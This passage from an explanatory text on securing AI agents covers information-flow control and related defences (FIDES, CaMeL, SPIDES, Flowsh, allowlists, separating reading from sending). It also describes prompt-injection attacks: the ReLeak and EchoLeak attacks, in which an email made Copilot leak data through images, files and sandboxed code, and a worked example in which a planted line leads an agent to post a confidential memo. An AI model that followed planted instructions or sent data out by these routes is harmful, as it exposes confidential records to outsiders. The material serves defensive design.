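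On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary question. They differed in how the data left:

| Route out | Boundary that failed | Date of Microsoft's fix |
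|---|---|---|
| An image in the answer | Bing fetched the image's address and passed the data to an outside server | 15 November |
| A file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background software opened a link inside the file | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The sandbox should have had no network access, but the code got out | 17 September |

Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last fix took about three months. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, and Cato knew of no customers affected.

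SearchLeak had already used Bing to send data out, and Microsoft fixed that flaw before Cato reported another route through Bing. The other two routes depended on Copilot's ability to write files and run code. According to Faisal, Cato says that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's defences against planted instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

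### Labels that stay with the data

Blocking each leak path only after someone finds it leaves the undiscovered ones open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Information-flow control also covers what happens afterwards. It labels data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before the agent sends anything.

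*SPA* (2026), which proposes such a system for agents that work across many requests, distinguishes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label controls where data may go, and for a document it can be the reader set. An integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence an important action. When the agent combines two items, it may send the result only to people in both reader sets, following the intersection rule for summaries, and the result is trusted only if both items are.

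The integrity label makes a second check possible. A company could let an agent answer Ben after it reads an outsider's email but block it from sending messages to new addresses.

Here are the labels for Carl's attack, with Ben asking his question in the shared channel:

| Agent's action | Ben's token | Who may read the context afterwards | Is the context trusted? | Flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
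| Reads Ben's question | Not needed | Ana, Ben, Carl | Yes | Not needed |
| Opens the launch plan | Permits it | Ana, Ben, Carl | No, because Carl can edit the plan | Not needed |
| Opens the memo | Permits it | Ben | No | Not needed |
| Posts an answer in the channel | Not needed | Ben | No | Blocks it, because Ana and Carl may not read the memo |
| Answers Ben privately | Not needed | Ben | No | Permits it |

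The token correctly permits the agent to read the memo, and the flow rule stops it from posting the memo's contents. The rule works even if nobody recognises Carl's line as an attack, and it would also block the post if the agent had opened the memo because it was being too thorough.

The private answer may still be wrong, because flow control restricts who receives data but doesn't check whether the data is true. Carl could use his line to tell the agent to assure Ben that the launch is on time, and the rule would permit that answer because it reveals nothing to anyone else.

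### FIDES

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, gives the agent's whole context one label for confidentiality and one for integrity. It works as follows:

1. Each tool result arrives with labels from its source.
2. If reading the result would make the context's labels more restrictive, the software can store it in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a separate model, which has no tools, answer a narrow question about the contents.
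4. If the planner needs to read the text itself, the text enters the context and the context takes on its labels.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the context's labels and those of the values in the call against the company's policy.

Variables are useful because a context label never becomes less restrictive on its own. Suppose Ben asks the agent to save the memo in his private folder and then post the launch date in the channel. If the agent read the memo while saving it, it could no longer post anything in the channel. If the memo stays in a variable, the agent can save it without reading it, and the context label still allows posts to the whole channel.

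Ben loses this advantage if the planner has to read the memo to answer his question. Only Ben is then permitted to read any later message from that context, even one that contains just a date from the launch plan.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It also uses two models, but the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens a document. For Ben's question, the program might be:

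```python
plan = open_document("launch plan")
risks = extract(plan, "What could delay the launch?")
post(channel, risks)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the launch plan in the variable "plan". A second model, which has no tools, does the extraction. The planning model never sees the text of the launch plan, so Carl's line cannot add a step that opens the memo.

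This program would miss the incident report, however. To find it, the program has to follow links:

```python
plan = open_document("launch plan")
links = extract(plan, "Which linked documents describe risks?")
reports = [open_document(link) for link in links]
risks = extract(reports, "What could delay the launch?")
post(channel, risks)
```

Carl can now influence which documents the program opens. If he adds a link to the memo and describes it as a risk, the second model may include it in the list. The interpreter would then open the linked document with Ben's token, without any change to the program.

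CaMeL therefore also labels values. According to *SPA*, each value carries "capabilities" that record where the data came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks them. These differ from Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to files. In the example, the variable "risks" depends on the memo, so only Ben may receive it, and the interpreter blocks the post.

Labelling each value restricts the program less than labelling the whole context. If the program also takes the launch date from the plan alone, it can still post that date in the channel after opening the memo.

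Values can also leak through the program's structure. For example, if a program requests an outside web page once for every engineer the memo lists for dismissal, each request contains only a public address, but the page's owner can count the requests. In CaMeL's strict mode, every operation inside a loop or conditional step inherits the labels of the data that controls that loop or step. This addresses the kind of leak Denning described in 1976, but it also blocks more harmless actions.

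### Tests of attack resistance, usefulness and cost

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It typically used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantees cover an agent's actions and where its data goes, so an attacker could still make a summary misleading.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) later found a larger loss of usefulness when it compared CaMeL with a new system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their flow policies, and about 15% more when neither did. CaMeL does not allow its second model to call tools. ELBA lets a helper model keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, but the labels then restrict which calls it can make.

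That comparison used 105 attacks, pairing each ordinary task with each planted one. Every model resisted all of them under both systems, even with the flow policies switched off, so the test cannot show what the policies add. Keeping the two models apart may have been enough by itself, or current models may recognise these attacks, which date from 2024. In either case, a company cannot infer from these results how the systems would fare against an attacker who had studied its particular agent.

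*Sightline* (2026) provides some evidence on a policy like that of FIDES. The policy blocks any call that has outside effects and carries an untrusted label. It stopped all 34 attack calls on AgentDojo, whether the researchers marked all tool results as untrusted or only those containing planted text.

Sightline is a general tool for summarising how data flows through applications built on language models. It can reduce label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call, so that the software can drop the labels of the rest. It removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. It also kept the labels of almost all the attacks' inputs, but a system that keeps every label gives a stronger guarantee, since one missing label can be enough to let a confidential document out.

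How a company divides work among agents also affects how much usefulness is lost. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each one had. Some of these features predicted the loss closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.96, where 1 means that two measures rank the systems identically. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss. In Ana's company, one agent could handle personnel files so that the agent posting launch updates would not acquire the files' labels.

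### Web pages and files

Labels are harder to assign in a browser, because one page can contain text from many people. The launch plan might be on a wiki page with Ben's instructions at the top and Carl's comments underneath. A single label for the page would mark either Ben's instructions as untrusted or Carl's comments as trusted.

SPIDES is a defence for browser agents, and its source code is in Microsoft's public collection. It combines a model for labelling content with a masking rule and policies for the agent's tools. *SPIDES* (2026) describes the defence as deterministic, so the same labels and action always lead to the same decision, unlike a classifier's estimate of whether a page looks malicious.

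Its developers also built MicroNet, a benchmark that measures both security and usefulness on a closed set of locally served websites. The attacks are synthetic and follow techniques that other researchers had published. This makes the tests repeatable and harmless, but good results on MicroNet would be weaker evidence of how well an agent would handle unfamiliar attacks or messy real websites.

An agent that can run commands could save part of the memo in a temporary file and read the file back a week later, when nothing in the new session connects the text with the memo. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell that stores the labels in the file's attributes on Linux, where they survive across tool calls, sessions and restarts. If the agent uploads the file to another service, that service must preserve the labels, since ordinary software usually discards such attributes.

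### Allowlists of destinations

A company can restrict where an agent sends data without labelling every document. The simplest way is an allowlist of outgoing destinations. For example, trusted software might let the launch agent post in the launch channel and send email to addresses inside the company, but block every other destination.

A domain allowlist can fail when a service on an approved domain contacts other servers. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which targeted Copilot, the browser contacted only approved Microsoft domains, but a service there contacted the attacker's server. Varonis therefore recommends reviewing every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. A wide entry such as "all of SharePoint" is also riskier than naming the company's own site, because other organisations, including an attacker's, have sites on the same domain.

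A hosted tool that processes retrieved data is also a destination for that data. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from company records and can process them either locally or through a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to whoever runs it, even if the assistant never sends the finished report to anyone. The list of destinations should therefore cover translation tools, web searches and other agents, as well as email addresses.

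An address can also become wrong after someone approves it. If the agent prepares a message on Friday and sends it on Monday, the recipient may have left the project in between. The software should check the recipient again immediately before sending.

### Links and images that load automatically

If an answer contains an image from an outside address, displaying the answer can send data to that address. The program that displays answers should therefore not load outside images, and should open links only when the user clicks them. Clicking a link can still leak data contained in its address, so the program could also show the full address first or allow only addresses supplied by trusted software.

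The system has to clean the answer before any of it reaches the screen. Varonis recommends doing this as the browser displays the answer, because in SearchLeak the cleaning came too late. Allowing only a short list of harmless formatting, such as headings and bold text, is also safer than searching for every dangerous form of link. The researchers who found EchoLeak got past a filter that caught only some of those forms.

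The same rule should apply to files. In ReLeak's second route, Microsoft's own software opened the link in a file Copilot had written, so the user's browser did not need to load anything.

### Separating reading from sending

An agent that can't send anything outside the company is much less useful to an outside attacker. One agent could read confidential documents and answer only its requester, and another could send external messages but never receive confidential text. If Ben wants to tell a supplier about a delay, he writes the message himself or approves the exact words, and the sending agent gets only those words.

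This works only if the reading agent has no way to send data out. Copilot's code sandbox should have had no network access, yet code in ReLeak sent data to an outside server. *MosaicLeaks* shows that even a tool meant for reading, such as web search, can reveal private facts through its queries. A company therefore has to treat searches, images, generated files and code as ways to send data out.

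Total separation is impractical for an agent that handles customer email, since it has to read messages from strangers and reply to them. The company can instead let the agent reply only to the sender and read only that customer's records. A planted instruction could then make the agent send only data that the customer is already allowed to have, provided the records are correctly separated and the sender's address is genuine.

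### What each control assumes about labels

Information-flow control often takes its confidentiality labels from ACLs, so any mistakes in the ACLs carry over to the labels. The salary table's ACL mistakenly lets all employees open it, so a flow rule would allow the agent to post the table in a staff channel. Integrity labels need a different source, because a list of who can read a document does not show who can edit it. The launch plan, for example, is confidential to the project but untrusted because Carl can edit it.

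| Control | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| FIDES | Every source has correct labels, and the context takes on the labels of everything the planner reads |
| CaMeL | Every value has correct labels, and the interpreter combines them correctly at each step |
| SPIDES | The labels correctly distinguish different content that a browser agent encounters |
| Flowsh | The labels stay with files when the agent writes, copies and reopens them |
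| Allowlist of destinations | No labels on the data, but every listed destination may receive anything the agent can send |
| Blocking automatic images and links | No labels on the data, but the software correctly identifies everything that can load |
| Separating reading from sending | Someone has correctly sorted tools and agents by the data they can read and the places they can reach |

Strict labels also block some legitimate uses. Flowsh's developers note that blocking violations without an approval process can prevent an agent from finishing harmless work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much an output reveals about its source, instead of treating any influence as complete disclosure. Such labels would permit more actions, but the amount revealed is hard to measure because a language model mixes many sources in one stream of text.

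The person who approves an exception needs authority over the data. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that may authorise one. The agent can get the address of the person Ben named from a staff directory and facts for the message from a document, but neither source can authorise sending the memo to someone else, even if the document contains a claim that human resources has agreed.
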